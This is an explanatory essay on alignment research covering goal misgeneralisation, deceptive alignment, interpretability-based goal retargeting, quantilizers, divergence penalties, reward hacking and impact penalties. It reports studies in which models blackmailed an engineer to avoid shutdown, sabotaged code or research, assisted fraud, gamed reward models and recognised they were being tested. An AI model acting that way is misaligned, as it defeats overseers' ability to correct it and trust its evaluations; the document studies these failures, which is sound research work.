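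In one example, developers train an agent to find its way through mazes and reward it for reaching a door. All the doors in training are red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in every training maze, and more training on those mazes won't favour either goal. The two goals lead to different behaviour only when the agent enters a maze with blue doors and some red objects that aren't doors.

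Hubinger and colleagues also describe a worse case, deceptive alignment, in which the network understands the training objective but pursues it only as a means to some other end. Such a network scores well in training, so a developer who looks only at the scores can't distinguish it from one that has the intended goal. Training systems that do no internal search might avoid the whole problem, but in 2019 nobody understood well which conditions lead a trained system to search internally.

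### The agent that ran past the coin

The first experimental demonstrations came from Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. One demonstration used CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for the coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers placed it at random instead, the agent still dodged obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

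Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system keeps its skills in a new environment but appears to pursue a different goal from the one its developers rewarded. In an ordinary failure, the system acts incompetently, as when an agent falls into a pit.

Goal misgeneralisation requires training varied enough to teach robust skills, and a proxy that correlates with the reward in training but not later. Both conditions are common. Langosco and colleagues expected networks to prefer proxies that are easier to learn than the real goal or that provide feedback more often. In another of their games, an agent needed keys to open chests and earned rewards only for opening chests. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it routinely collected every key before opening the remaining chests, though the spare keys were useless.

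Different parts of the same agent had learned different wrong goals. In the coin agent, the part that chose moves had learned to go right, while the part that estimated how well the game was going had learned to value a particular location.

A later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), found that the coin mattered little. A standard agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The small difference could have arisen because the standard agent was better at staying alive.

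The problem was easy to fix in this game. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent's goal generalised much better if just 2 per cent of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that scattering the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough. A maze where the agent looked for cheese needed more variation. The cheese had always been in the top right corner, and when the researchers placed it at random within a region around that corner, the agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

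In each case, though, the researchers knew which two features to separate because they had made them occur together in training. A developer who hasn't noticed that two features always occur together won't think to add examples where they don't.

### Whether there is a place to put a goal

Soares claimed that most of the alignment problem lies in aiming powerful cognition at anything at all. This led some readers to think that an AI will have a "goal slot", a place in its design that holds a single objective, and that the hard part is getting the right objective into it. Soares replied that he expects the first minds people build to be tangles of improvised mechanisms, with no separate goal that the rest of the system serves. What such a system eventually does will depend on how it resolves its internal conflicts as it reflects on itself. Building a system with even a rough goal slot that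 stays stable through this process would require a far better understanding of cognition than building a mind at all.

Soares expects a full superintelligence to have settled on a particular goal, at least in its behaviour. By then, he says, it won't let anyone change that goal. He offers the diamond maximiser as an exercise in giving an AI a chosen goal, and complains that people respond with training schemes that might make an AI care a little about diamonds in some contexts. Joe Carlsmith, by contrast, argues that imperfect motives may be enough.

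One reply was that people already aim powerful systems quite well, since chess programs play chess. A defender of Soares answered that a chess program models only chess, and that it is much harder to build a system that can understand and act in the whole world yet consistently pursues only chess.

Another reader distinguished two kinds of slot. The first holds temporary subgoals, such as "left foot forward", which coordinate a walking robot's parts so that it doesn't trip. This is a natural way to organise any flexible system, so future AIs will probably have something like it. The second holds one final goal that lower-level processes can't change. This rarely works in practice, and the reader doubted that AIs would have such a slot while developers could still influence their goals. If this is right, developers may find a slot and write a goal into it, but the system will overwrite it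 at the next step.

Readers also questioned whether reflection would make a system's goals consistent, since humans are general intelligences and their goals remain rather messy. In one example, a machine that wants water learns that there is ordinary water and heavy water. It might waste resources switching between the two, settle on one, or give 90 per cent of its effort to one and 10 per cent to the other. The argument for consistency is that a divided system keeps undoing its own work, so its parts gain by compromising or by one of them taking over. That makes prolonged conflict less likely, but it doesn't determine which goals the system ends up with. A reader who expected this kind of reflection said that a system roughly aimed at some goal might or might not end up pursuing it. Soares thought ordinary training would probably fail here, but said one could justify perhaps 90 per cent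 confidence in such a claim, not 99.9 per cent.

The coin agent's two parts had learned different proxies, which fits Soares's picture of a tangle. The agent could not reflect, so it is not evidence for or against his further claim about reflection.

### Retargeting the search

If developers can't rely on training to install a goal, they might install it by hand. Wentworth proposed this in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), under the slogan "Just Retarget the Search". The proposal relies on interpretability, the study of what a network's internal parts represent and do. Developers would find the system's internal concept for whatever they want it to pursue, find the general process it uses to search for plans, and rewire that process to aim at the concept. To get the owner's car painted pink, for example, they would find the system's representation of "the owner's car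 is pink" and connect it to the search process.

This would eliminate the inner alignment problem, because the developers would set the network's objective directly, but they would still have to choose the right target. Wentworth conceded that the proposal is not robust enough to try on a superintelligence, since a slightly wrong target would be fatal. He expected that developers would have to compose the target in the system's own conceptual language, because it might not already exist there. He also expected that they would have to repeat the rewiring during training, before a partly formed search settled on some other goal. He guessed that "what the user intends" would be easier to express than "human values".

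The proposal assumes that the system has a usable concept of the target and a search process general enough to accept a new goal. Wentworth went on to study natural latents because of the first assumption. In his 2025 update to *The Plan*, he is still working towards retargeting, but he says the question of how networks represent the structure of their environment is wide open.

### Finding the concept

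Researchers first hoped to match each neuron in a network to one concept. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts how that failed and how researchers had more success in 2023 by matching concepts to combinations of neurons. By 2024 and 2025 this approach had problems too. Different teams produced different maps of the same network, and a combination that seemed to mean "God" might also respond to text with no religious content.

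The original hope partly revived in 2026. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, that about 90 per cent of the units examined have one main job. *I Can See Everything*, a commentary, considers the work an important advance but warns that the figure is not directly comparable with the 1.7 per cent people cite alongside it, and that interpretability is not about to be solved.

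A neuron with one main function is useful only if some group of neurons has the right function. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* warns that even if a network has concepts corresponding to what people care about, they may be very fuzzy. Like Yudkowsky, one reader of *The Plan* doubts that a machine would share concepts that depend on the mind using them, such as love and humour. If that doubt is right, developers would have to aim the machine at something like coherent extrapolated volition, which it would be unlikely to have a concept of unless someone taught it one.

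### Finding the search

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubted in the comments on Wentworth's proposal that there would be a search worth retargeting. Search takes a lot of computation, and a network that can perform 10¹⁵ operations cannot compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, but then most of the optimisation happens when it generates those plans, and the mechanism that generates them may already be biased towards the old goal.

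Another commenter gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with specialised rules for judging which positions are likely to win. Someone could tell its search to maximise the number of pawns instead. But its rules for judging positions and its tables of solved endgames would then be useless, so it would play the new game badly.

Wentworth replied that a good searcher can generate its own shortcuts. To find a route through a maze, for example, it can first ignore the walls and measure the straight-line distance to the exit, which is a useful guide to direction for any destination. He also noted that people take on quite arbitrary jobs, such as finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice or shipping books abroad by Christmas. In a system like that, the search calls itself repeatedly to solve subproblems, and developers would retarget only the outermost call.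 Shah accepted that a trained system could have this design and saw no very strong reason why retargeting would fail in it. He still expected real systems to rely more on habits suited to their training and less on search.

The clearest case of a trained network learning to search is an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Its designers gave it no planning algorithm and no model of the game, but according to *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), it learned an implicit model of the grid and plans by searching over it. So training can produce a search, as Hubinger and colleagues suspected. But Sokoban offers no goal to give the agent other than pushing boxes onto targets.

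The evidence for language models is patchier. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) tested whether Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters plan ahead without writing the plan out. They count something as planning only if an internal representation of a future word both causes the model to produce that word and shapes the words before it. For example, a model about to call someone who handles financial records "an accountant" has to choose "an" before it reaches the noun. The smallest models always wrote "a". The 14-billion-parameter model usually chose correctly, and switching off its internal features for "accountant" made it worse at choosing "an".

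Rhyming couplets require planning over a longer distance. Earlier work had shown that Claude 3.5 Haiku, given a first line ending in "grab it", selects "rabbit" in advance and writes a line that leads up to it. Hanna and Ameisen could steer the larger Qwen models towards a new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, but the rest of the line did not adapt. With the last word removed, the steered lines led to the new rhyme no more often than the original lines did. They concluded that models acquire planning task by task rather than as one general mechanism.

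In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) found that a network can represent information without using it. In the largest models of three families, they could read information about the coming rhyme from the network's activity at the break between a poem's first and second lines. They then replaced that activity with activity from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the new rhyme replaced the original up to 63 per cent of the time. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the change had almost no effect, because those models still drew the rhyme from the last word of the first line. A developer could likewise find a concept of human welfare in a system and wrongly assume that the system acts on it.

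*Searching for Goals* describes a direct, small-scale attempt at retargeting. The agent had about 5 million parameters and played Craftax, a survival game in which players gather materials, make tools and fight monsters. The researchers first looked for a representation of the agent's current goal. Their probes predicted its goals well, but so did probes given only the contents of the game screen. Intervening on what the original probes had found did not redirect the agent.

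They then trained copies of the agent on other rewards, such as killing cows, and replaced the original's weights with the copy's wherever the two differed most. Replacing between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01 to 1 per cent of the total, was enough to make the original pursue the new goal as well as the retrained copy did. But each goal had its own set of weights, and the researchers found no common set that could be edited to give the agent an arbitrary goal. They compare what they changed to reflexes, such as a stronger tendency to attack a cow when one is near.

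These results count against Wentworth's second assumption for small systems. They are weaker evidence about the most capable systems, which are much larger, because Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increases with size. Today's agents also do much of their planning in written text, where anyone can give them a new temporary goal by changing the request. Something else makes the model follow one request and refuse another, and developers currently shape that by training.

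### How far alignment training carries over

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies, placed in fictional dilemmas, sometimes did things like blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training models not to do this. Most of its experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, whose initial training text predated the published scenarios and so could not have included them. The figures below are Sonnet 4's averages across three tests, which tempted the model to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

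| Further training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | about 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples, with more explicit ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

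The advice data looked the least like the tests. In those conversations, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the model only had to give thoughtful advice. In the tests, the model itself faced the temptation and had the tools to act on it. The advice data still matched the results of 28 times as much text about temptations like those in the tests, and it produced the best overall result on a separate, automated audit of the model's behaviour.

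Another drawback of training on test-like cases was that it lowered misbehaviour on the tests but not on separate audits, which removed a warning sign and left much of the problem in place. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that was trained on such cases, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such cases.

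Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model why some actions are better works better than only showing it good actions. Comparing the second and third rows supports this, since the AI resists the temptation in both sets. The advice experiment is harder to interpret. Its most important step was the last, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent. The rewriting may have improved the answers in several ways at once, and the researchers say they don't fully understand why several of their methods work.

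The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well, few of which resembled the tests. With enough of this material, the rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent. In separate runs, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Variety also helped, as the model improved faster on the tests when it was given tools during safety training, even though the tools were never useful for the task. This resembles placing the coins at random, except that nobody had to know exactly which false cue to remove.

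A score near zero on a misalignment evaluation does not establish that a model is aligned. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* discusses how Sonnet 4.5 showed no misalignment in some of Anthropic's evaluations but had realised it was being tested. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) also describe new failures, in which frontier models sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled data and coached whistleblowers.

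Kutasov and colleagues showed that some training generalises widely, but they did not show that training usually does. Some of their results also suggest a narrow effect. In one test, Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Models trained on the constitution gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and this difference persisted even in Opus 4.5. To some extent, the training had taught them facts about a character called Claude without making them act as that character everywhere.

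## Limiting how hard a system optimises

If training gives a system only roughly the intended goal, its makers may still be able to stop it from pursuing that goal too hard. Capping the score does not do this because, as the pink-car example showed, an agent that can score at most 1 still gains by making success slightly more certain. More generally, according to Arbital, an agent will prefer to use up all the energy in the universe if every plan has a slightly better alternative that takes one more erg (a tiny unit of energy).

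### Accepting any plan that is good enough

Satisficing changes the decision rule, so that the agent accepts any plan whose expected utility is above a threshold, such as 0.95. A ceiling on utility changes only the utility function, so the agent must still choose a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success over one with a 0.999 chance. A satisficer may choose either, so it is at least free to paint the car and stop.

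A system that only needs a chance of success above 0.95 is just as free to choose an extreme plan. Filling the galaxies with pink cars, with a 0.99999999 chance of success, meets that threshold. So does building a second system that maximises. Arbital points out that at many steps of a search, taking the highest-ranking option is as easy as taking a random good one, and the threshold gives no reason to prefer the random one.

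Choosing at random among the acceptable plans helps only if each has a sensible probability of being chosen. The four outcomes in the earlier pink-car table had starting probabilities of 90, 9, 0.9 and 0.1 per cent, and three of them include at least one pink car. If the agent accepts those three and chooses among them with equal probability, it turns all reachable matter into pink cars a third of the time. If it keeps their starting proportions, it does so 1 per cent of the time and paints one car 90 per cent of the time.

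### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at MIRI, built such weights into a design called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) motivates the design with the example of a system that has to make money on the stock market and takes no account of whether it causes a crash.

A quantilizer needs a base distribution, a reference distribution over actions that its designers presume to be fairly safe. This could be what people do when they are given the same task. The quantilizer ranks these actions by score, keeps the top fraction q and draws one at random, in proportion to the base probabilities. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, writes the rule like this, with D(a) as the base probability of action a:

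chance of taking a = D(a) ÷ q if a is in the top fraction, and 0 if it is below

An action on the boundary gets the remaining probability. When q is 1, the agent imitates the base, and as q approaches 0, it tends towards taking the highest-scoring action that the base ever takes.

No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was, and a limit on harm follows directly. Let c(a) be the harm that action a does, which can be zero but not negative. Then:

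expected harm = sum of (chance of taking a) × c(a) ≤ sum of (D(a) ÷ q) × c(a) = (1/q) × expected harm under the base

Suppose the base causes a disaster one time in a million and q is 0.01. The quantilizer then causes a disaster at most one time in ten thousand, even if every disastrous action is among the top-scoring 1%. The proof doesn't depend on what the harm is, so nobody has to list the dangers in advance.

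The table applies the rule to the careless score from the pink-car example, which increases with the number of pink cars.

| q | No pink car | One pink car | Every car in town pink | All reachable matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 18% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| 0.001 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

At q = 0.1 the agent paints one car 90 per cent of the time, while the Boltzmann optimiser never does so more than 28 per cent of the time with the same score. But q has to be about right, because at 0.01 the agent never does what the owner wanted.

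Taylor also proved that no other rule gives a better guarantee if all one knows is that the base does little harm on average. An adversary who sees the agent's strategy and then decides which actions are harmful, subject to that average, would choose the action whose probability the agent has raised by the largest factor. A quantilizer raises no action's probability by more than a factor of 1/q. An agent that takes actions the base never takes has no guarantee, because the adversary can make those actions harmful without changing the base's average.

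### Many choices in a row

The bound covers a single draw, so an agent that makes a fresh draw at every step runs the increased risk every time. With a risk of one in ten thousand per step, the chance of a disaster within 10,000 steps can be as high as 63 per cent, compared with about 1 per cent for the base.

A quantilizer that draws each step separately gives weaker protection against harms that take several steps. Suppose a disaster requires three steps in a row, each with a one in a hundred chance under the base distribution. The disaster then has a one in a million chance under that distribution. But if each step is the top-scoring option at its stage, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 takes all three every time. Three separate draws can multiply the probability of harm by up to (1/q)³, which here is a million.

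The agent could instead draw once from the top fraction q of whole plans, and the factor of 1/q would then apply to everything it does. But this would make it much less selective. For a plan of 100 steps, q = 0.01 is equivalent to choosing from the top 95.5 per cent at each step, which hardly differs from imitation.

### Choosing among states when some rewards are false

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) applies the idea to agents whose reward signal is sometimes wrong. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reading. The paper measures regret, the true reward an agent loses per step compared with the best policy, on a scale from 0 to 1. Agents that try to maximise reward can have a regret close to 1, even if they try to allow for false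 readings.

Their quantilizing agent explores until it has visited every state, picks at random among the states whose observed reward is above a threshold, and stays there. If a share s of states give false readings, the best threshold is 1 − √s, and the bound is:

average regret ≤ 1 − (1 − √s)²

If 0.1 per cent of states are corrupt, the threshold is about 0.968. The theorem assumes that good states are plentiful, so at least 3.2 per cent of all states are above the threshold, and at most one in 32 of those is corrupt. The agent therefore has at least a 96.8 per cent chance of a true reward of at least 0.968, so its regret is at most about 0.06. If 4 per cent of states are corrupt, the bound rises to 0.36.

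The theorem also assumes that the agent can stay in any state and can never get trapped. This excludes irreversible disasters, which matter a great deal for an agent that tries every state before choosing one. The result is about long-run average reward, after exploration ends.

What the agent randomises over also matters. In another example, one action leads to a good state and many others lead to a corrupt one. An agent that picks an action at random nearly always ends up in the corrupt state, but one that picks a state at random ends up there only half the time. Choosing at random from the highest-scoring plans has a similar weakness, because most of those plans may collect their reward from a single corrupt state.

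### When quantilizing fails

Taylor's guarantee assumes that whatever the score leaves out can only make things worse. Carey examined what happens when it can also make things better. Suppose nine in ten of people's actions have a hidden benefit of 1 and the rest have a hidden harm of 9. The average is zero, so imitating people looks harmless. But if the harmful tenth also has the highest scores, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks only from that tenth and causes a harm of 9 every time. If hidden benefits have no upper limit, only plain imitation has a guarantee. If hidden harm has a limit instead, either pure imitation or pure optimisation has a better guarantee than any quantilizer between them.

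Carey also tested quantilizers on three games with faulty scores. The quantilizers learned to imitate the top-scoring share of a set of human demonstrations. In a driving game, the score rewarded being far to the right, so an agent that maximised it stayed on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish. In a pinball game, an agent could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers.

By the true measure, the quantilizers beat the maximisers in all three games. With q = 0.01, they clearly beat plain imitation in the walking game but did somewhat worse than it in the driving game and in pinball, the only game where the theory offered a guarantee. A shortage of data may partly explain the pinball result, since there were only 380 demonstrations and the top hundredth of those is about four games.

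### Setting q by how reliable the goal is

Designers could set q by measuring how reliable the score is. If the score is wrong by at most B on average for actions drawn from the base, it is wrong by at most B/q on average for the quantilizer's actions, by the same proof as before. The average true value of the quantilizer's actions is therefore at least their average score minus B/q, and the best q maximises this lower bound.

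For example, if base actions have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, the top fraction q has an average score of 1 − q/2, and the guaranteed value is highest when q = √(2B). With an average error B of 0.02, q is 0.2 and the guaranteed value is 0.8, compared with 0.48 for imitation. If the error is a hundred times smaller, the agent can optimise harder, with q = 0.02, and the guaranteed value rises to 0.98.

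B is hard to measure. A sample of test cases gives a good estimate if no single error can be very large, but it will usually miss an error that is both rare and enormous. Being 95 per cent confident that the base's risk of disaster is below one in a million would require about three million trials without a disaster. It would also require knowing the true value of each test case, and people's judgements of what they can't observe are unreliable.

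### Penalties for departing from a base policy

Developers of language models commonly use a different limit. During reinforcement learning they penalise the model for moving away from a base policy, usually the model as it was before this stage. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the same measure that de Blanc used to compare models of the world. Training then tries to maximise:

λ × expected score − divergence from the base policy

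Marklund and colleagues call λ the optimisation pressure and show that the best solution is again the Boltzmann optimiser, with λ in place of k and the base policy as the starting distribution. A divergence penalty therefore works like a cap on k and has the same problem with the pink-car score.

This is because divergence is an average. A quantilizer limits how much more likely each action can become, but a policy with only a divergence limit can use most of it to make one very unlikely action much more likely. The table compares three limits. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 never diverges from its base by more than 6.6 bits, so the divergence limit in the second row is also 6.6 bits.

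| Limit | Highest chance of a disaster that the base causes one time in a million | Highest chance of an action that the base never takes |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer with q = 0.01 | 0.01% | 0% |
| Divergence of at most 6.6 bits | about 38% | 0% |
| At most 1% of probability moved | about 1% | 1% |

The last row is a limit on total variation distance, the amount of probability that a policy moves from some actions to others. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that under this limit, only the actions that maximise the score become more likely. This is a problem if those are the actions we fear, even when the base policy is perfectly trustworthy. A limit on divergence is safer in this respect, because divergence becomes infinite if the new policy gives any probability to an action that the base policy never takes.

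### Some pressure can beat none

Marklund and colleagues' earlier theorems show that an agent under unlimited pressure needs an objective containing a great deal of information to be safe. Their third theorem, which they call Goldilocks' Law, concerns limited pressure. It compares the agent with the best policies anyone could choose while knowing nothing about the environment or the designer's wishes. However little information the designer can convey, some objective within that limit, combined with some pressure above zero, makes the agent do better on average than those uninformed policies. This holds as long as some of the uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others.

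The proof uses an objective made of a small multiple η of the true value plus random noise. As the pressure rises from zero, the agent's average true value starts to change at this rate:

initial gain per unit of pressure = η × average variance of the true value among the uninformed policies

The noise doesn't affect this rate because it is unrelated to the true value. The condition makes the variance positive, so the first small increase in pressure must help. If half the uninformed policies are worth 0.4 and half 0.6, the variance is 0.01. With η = 0.1, each unit of pressure adds about 0.001 at first.

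The gain may be very small, and the theorem doesn't show where more pressure starts to do harm. It also proves only that some helpful objective exists. Real objectives have systematic errors, which may not cancel out. In the railway example, even the first increase in pressure did harm when all four outcomes started out equally likely.

### When the base is only an imitation

A developer would like to keep an agent close to trusted people, but in practice the base policy is a model trained to imitate people. Cohen and colleagues show that staying close to the imitator may not keep the agent close to the people. Suppose people never press a certain button, but the imitator is uncertain about this and assigns a 1 per cent probability to pressing it. An agent that matches the imitator, pressing the button 1 per cent of the time, has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from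 the people.

Their main theorem is about an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave. Each extra bit in a hypothesis's program halves its starting weight. Every hypothesis has a rival that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, and then predicts score-maximising behaviour. The rival's program needs only enough extra bits to describe the event, the score and a search for high-scoring actions. Until the event happens, all the evidence fits both hypotheses equally well, so the imitator cannot rule the rival out.

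Once the event occurs, the agent can maximise its score for the rest of its operation with a total divergence of only about that many bits. If the number is 200 and the agent goes on to write a million words, the divergence averages 0.0002 bits per word.

More training data hardly helps, because simple new events keep happening. Cohen and colleagues note that developers of self-driving cars still meet unprecedented road conditions despite having enormous datasets.

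They looked for a similar effect in Mixtral, an open language model. One copy played a teacher and another a student, and the teacher earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. The teacher had a total divergence budget of 10 or 20 nats (about 14 or 29 bits) for each conversation. It learned to say nothing, and the student then usually said nothing too. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The first few silences used most of the budget. After those, the model gave further silence a high probability, so staying silent added very little divergence.

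A divergence budget of 10 nats should allow only behaviour that the base model produces at least about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly ignores remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". GPT-3.5 chose the 20-nat agent's transcripts over the base model's in only 11.3 per cent of comparisons. With the same total budget, longer conversations had at least as high a share of silences, so a low divergence per word does not rule out this behaviour.

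The ideal imitator is very different from any real system, and Mixtral is an old model. The experiment also tests only part of the argument. It shows that a trained agent can easily push an imitator into simple behaviour that people would not show, but that behaviour was bad rather than catastrophic.

Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator. It keeps every hypothesis about people's behaviour that is still reasonably plausible, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these hypotheses gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a human for help. If one of these hypotheses is true, any action that people would never take gets a probability of zero, so the imitator can't take it. The requests for help become rarer over time. However, nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

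### Recent tests on language models and robots

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to optimise a language model's answers without retraining it. The model writes n answers, and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. As with a quantilizer, this limits how much more likely any answer can become. An answer can be picked only if it is among the n drafts, so it is at most n times as likely as it would be in a single draft.

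Research in 2025 and 2026 has looked for gentler versions of best-of-n. Soft best-of-n picks one of the answers at random, favouring those with higher scores. It has one setting for the number of answers and another for how strongly it favours high scores. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) introduces a version with a single setting, in which the number of answers is drawn from a Poisson distribution. This version comes provably close to the best possible trade-off between reward and divergence. Developers can change these settings to adjust the optimisation pressure without training a new model for each level.

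Another approach is to distrust certain high scores. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) adapts techniques from curiosity-driven exploration to make best-of-n sampling pessimistic, using one existing reward model. Previous work combined several reward models, which took more computation and reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. The new method assumes that the reward model's errors are not the worst possible. This assumption is reasonable for ordinary errors, but it gives up the protection against an adversary that makes the quantilizer's bound attractive.

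The gains from soft selection can be modest. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested it on models that control robots, with 75 candidate actions at a time. Without selection, the robots completed 43.8 per cent of tasks safely and broke safety rules in 10.3 per cent. The better soft settings raised safe completion by about 8 to 9 percentage points. Very soft selection lost most of this gain, and very sharp selection favoured actions whose scores were overestimated. No setting was best for both safe completion and rule-breaking under every type of error.

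The 10.3 per cent also shows why a limit of this kind can't do much for such a robot. A factor of 75 is useful if the base breaks a rule once in a million attempts. If the base breaks a rule once in every ten attempts, the bound is above 100 per cent and so excludes nothing.

### Power-seeking without maximising

Some arguments that advanced AI would seek power assume that it maximises something. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) prove that the tendency extends to many other decision rules, including satisficing and quantilizing.

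They illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. If the player goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he survives and can reach either a cherry or an apple. The table shows how often each rule makes survival more likely than death across the six possible ways of assigning the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes. The row for quantilizing assumes a base distribution in which all three outcomes are equally likely.

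| Decision rule | Survival more likely | Death more likely | Equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise utility | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 | – |
| Minimise utility | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 | – |
| Boltzmann rule | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 | – |
| Satisfice with a threshold of 3 | 2 of 6 | – | 4 of 6 |
| Quantilize with q = 2/3 | 2 of 6 | – | 4 of 6 |
| Pick an outcome at random | 6 of 6 | – | – |

Two outcomes require survival and only one requires death, so no rule favours death more often than survival. Turner and Tadepalli prove more generally that if staying alive or gaining resources gives access to n times as many comparable outcomes, then at least n times as many assignments of utility favour it as oppose it.

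The agent in the random row isn't trying to survive, and does so only because most outcomes involve survival. The proof for quantilizers likewise assumes a base that treats all outcomes as equally likely. If the base is instead people's ordinary conduct, and people grab power one time in a million, then a quantilizer with q = 0.01 grabs power at most one time in ten thousand, however many outcomes power would open up. The theorem is therefore a problem for rules that reduce effort without any information about which actions are normal, such as a bare threshold, but much less of a problem for a quantilizer with a good base. Turner and Tadepalli add that their results don't prove anyone will build an AI that seeks power over people.

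### The price in usefulness

A quantilizer can reliably do only what its base already does now and then. If people succeed at a job one time in ten, setting q to 0.1 can make success likely while multiplying the risk of disaster by at most ten. If they would succeed one time in a billion, q has to be about one in a billion, and a one-in-a-million risk of disaster then has no useful limit. Roughly:

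limit on the risk = base's chance of disaster ÷ base's chance of success

The method therefore suits jobs that the base is much more likely to complete than to turn into a disaster, such as painting a car or most routine programming. But as Marklund and colleagues point out, the great promise of superintelligence is that it could do what people don't know how to do, such as curing cancer. A similar worry about the long run, raised on Arbital, is that if a very good future is improbable as things stand, a quantilizer will tend to aim for something less.

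Developers could use a quantilizer that has worked well as the base for another, but each round with q = 0.1 can multiply the risk by 10. After three rounds, the risk can be 1,000 times the original.

Divergence penalties have a similar drawback. Cohen and colleagues say that any penalty strong enough to prevent radically inhuman behaviour could also limit what a superhuman system can achieve. They hope for a system that is somewhat better than people, is not catastrophic, and sometimes has to stop and ask for help. Marklund and colleagues see reducing the risk without giving up capability as an important open problem.

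Limiting optimisation worsens the results, which also gives operators a continuing reason to loosen the limit. Cutting q from 0.01 to 0.009 may noticeably improve the results and raises the upper bound on the risk by only about 11 per cent, but 22 successive cuts of 10 per cent would raise that bound about tenfold.

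## Limiting side effects on the rest of the world

A quantilizer limits how far an agent departs from ordinary behaviour, regardless of how that behaviour affects the world. An impact penalty instead reduces the agent's reward for changing things that its task did not require it to change, without limiting how hard it pursues the task. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) describes the aim as the "do nothing else" part of a task. This appeals to designers because they could never list everything that, for example, a car-painting robot should leave alone.

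Because the penalty is part of the objective, a plan with huge effects will score very well if the measure misses them. The agent may also work hard to cancel small effects that nobody minds. A robot trying to reduce every measured change to zero might stop the neighbours from seeing the pink car, in case they talked about it.

Most proposals have the same form:

total reward = task reward − β × deviation from a baseline

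Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, explain the role of the weight β with two tasks. In one, an agent has to cross a room quickly, and a vase stands on the shortest path. In the other, it has to make an omelette. Breaking a vase or an egg is irreversible, so a ban on irreversible actions would also forbid the omelette. With a suitable β, the agent still breaks eggs to make the omelette but goes around the vase, because breaking it would save only a few seconds.

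### What to compare the world with

The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer while the agent walks to a square elsewhere. If the customer eats the dish, nobody can restore the starting state, so the agent takes the dish off the belt before it reaches the customer. This is interference, in which the agent blocks changes that people or natural processes would have made.

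The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing from the start. The customer eats in that world too, so the agent has no reason to touch the sushi. But suppose the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase is broken in the baseline, so the agent incurs a penalty for as long as the real vase stays whole. It therefore rescues the vase, collects the reward and puts the vase back on the belt, which is called offsetting.

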